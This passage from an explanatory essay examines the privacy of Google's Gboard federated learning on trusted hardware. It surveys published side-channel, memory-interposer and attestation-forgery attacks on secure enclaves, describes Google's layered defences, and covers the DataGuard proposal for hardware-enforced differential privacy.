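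An operator can set up an attack in advance by inventing clients. In a simplified version of the program, the researchers added 99 fake reports of one address before the target's report arrived, and could then always tell whether the target had reported that address or another. In a harder test, the target had visited one of 1,000 popular sites. The attack always detected whether the site was one of 301 that might reveal the user's language or location, and it identified the exact site at a rate well above chance.

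Zhang and colleagues propose adding a random number of dummy entries to the list so that its length satisfies differential privacy. About 200 dummies are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which adds negligible overhead when 10,000 people take part. This protected the step where the program adds noise to the counts, but the program still leaked information earlier, when it read the reports. Sending uploads through an independent gateway would also help, because the operator would not know which machine was handling the target's data.

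Intel's hardware has similar problems. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on a protected machine and inferred users' prompts from which parts of memory the model accessed while looking up each piece of text. Training a keyboard model also involves looking up words, so it might leak them in the same way unless programmers prevent it.

A malicious program can leak far more by accessing memory in a prearranged pattern. In a test reported in *SNPeek*, such a program sent users' data to the operator at 497 kilobits a second without errors, fast enough to copy thousands of text messages in a few seconds. Auditors might spot such code in a public program, but they couldn't inspect the per-user processing that Google may keep secret. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that side channels limit the guarantee for that processing.

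### Breaking into the hardware

Other attacks defeat the protection itself. Three published in 2025 place a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on the type in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the device records encrypted data and builds a dictionary for values that have few possibilities. This works because the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way. The TEE.fail attack also extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, which let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

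AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such hardware is supposed to protect against physical access. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of access.

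For Gboard, the objection depends on whom the user distrusts. Google's locks and guards can keep thieves away from the servers, but they don't protect users from Google, which owns the building, or from a government that can compel Google to let it in.

The attacks have continued in 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a cheap device that stops a server's memory from storing new data, so the processor keeps using old values. It disrupted protected machines from Intel and AMD and let the researchers forge attestations on Intel's. Two attacks on AMD's hardware need no device. *Mior* (2026) describes how an operator can use only software to read and change protected memory or forge an attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data from traces left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News covered both attacks in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue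 Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

Chip makers can correct some software flaws with updates, and Google's access policies can require a minimum version of AMD's security software. But an update can't recover data that somebody has already copied. The key service is the most valuable target, because an attacker who broke into it could decrypt every upload whose key had not yet expired.

Another weakness of attestation is that it identifies a machine's software but not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers could divert some attested connections to a machine they had compromised. Meta's system for WhatsApp is among those affected, but the article does not mention Google's.

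These papers show what a hostile operator could do to such machines. They are not evidence that anyone at Google has carried out such an attack, and several of the attacks take a lot of skill. But a successful attack now exposes what people typed, whereas the old server held gradients or masked sums.

### Google's defence

Google no longer considers the location of the data essential to federated learning. Its 2024 definition requires that clients "maintain full control over their data", including which programs may use it and how those programs anonymise it. By that standard the new system is an improvement, since a phone can refuse to upload unless every program that might process its data is known. In the old system the data stayed on the phone, but users could not verify what the server did with the updates.

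This argument is reasonable about verification, and gradients were never as harmless as the old rule implied. It is less convincing about control, because although owners can opt out, Google's software on the phone makes every other decision for them. The change also replaces a promise that ordinary people could understand, "Your typing stays on your phone", with a guarantee that depends on attestations, policies and a log that few users will ever read.

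Google also accepts that the protected hardware will sometimes fail. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels, so they want a second layer of protection. In their system for simple statistics, phones encrypt their answers so that the server can add them up without decrypting them. Individual answers stay encrypted even inside the protected hardware. Small committees of phones hold what the server needs to decrypt the noisy total. Each phone sends its data in a single message, which removes the main obstacle to using older secure aggregation methods.

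Google is introducing this second layer for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content, to cover statistics about how well a safety feature works. In its present form the layer computes only sums, so it would not work for the new Gboard training, where the program needs to read the text. People's typing relies on hardware alone for now, though Gascón and Raykova hope to support more kinds of computation.

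### Enforcing local noise in the device

Local noise avoids these dependencies on the server, but only if the device really adds it. The company that wants the data often writes the randomiser. In *DataGuard*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) propose changing the chip so that an app can't send anything without the required noise.

DataGuard applies to accelerators, the specialised processors that train neural networks. The device's owner sets a total privacy budget. A trusted program on the device uses this budget to work out how much noise each update needs and how many updates the app may send. The app can then run any calculation on the private data, but the accelerator labels the results as sensitive.

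To send data out, the app must use an instruction that adds Gaussian noise. The hardware labels the result as noised and keeps a running total of the squares of the original numbers. A second instruction, "audit", checks that the length of the whole update is within a fixed cap $C$ and counts how many updates the app has used. The trusted program releases only data that passes these checks.

If a dishonest app puts someone's photograph through the noise instruction instead of a gradient, the photograph gets the same protection a gradient would. Any two outputs within the cap differ by at most $2C$, and the hardware adds enough noise to hide a difference of that size, whatever the numbers represent. The guarantee therefore covers everything the app computed from the user's data, as the strict definition of local privacy requires. An extended version allows more efficient training but protects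 only single records.

Software could do some of this, but Sanjaya and colleagues explain why it would be harder. An independent expert could approve the app's code but would have to approve it again after every change. A trusted training library could add the noise itself, but such libraries are large, and even a small rounding error can break the privacy guarantee without visibly harming the model.

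In simulations of four accelerators, the basic version slowed training by 0.2% or less on average, and the extended version by at most about 0.5%. The extra circuits took up about 0.01% of the chip's area. Nobody has yet built such a chip for sale, and the design doesn't work on graphics processors.

DataGuard also requires trust in the device's main processor and system software. This suits a hospital that runs an outside company's training program on its own servers. It would do little for an Android user who distrusts Google or an iPhone user who distrusts Apple, because the distrusted company supplies the system software. DataGuard also tracks data only inside the accelerator. It would have missed Flo's survey answers, which would not have passed through the accelerator on their way to Meta.

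The hardware enforces whatever $\varepsilon$ the owner chooses, but it doesn't make the noise any less damaging to accuracy.
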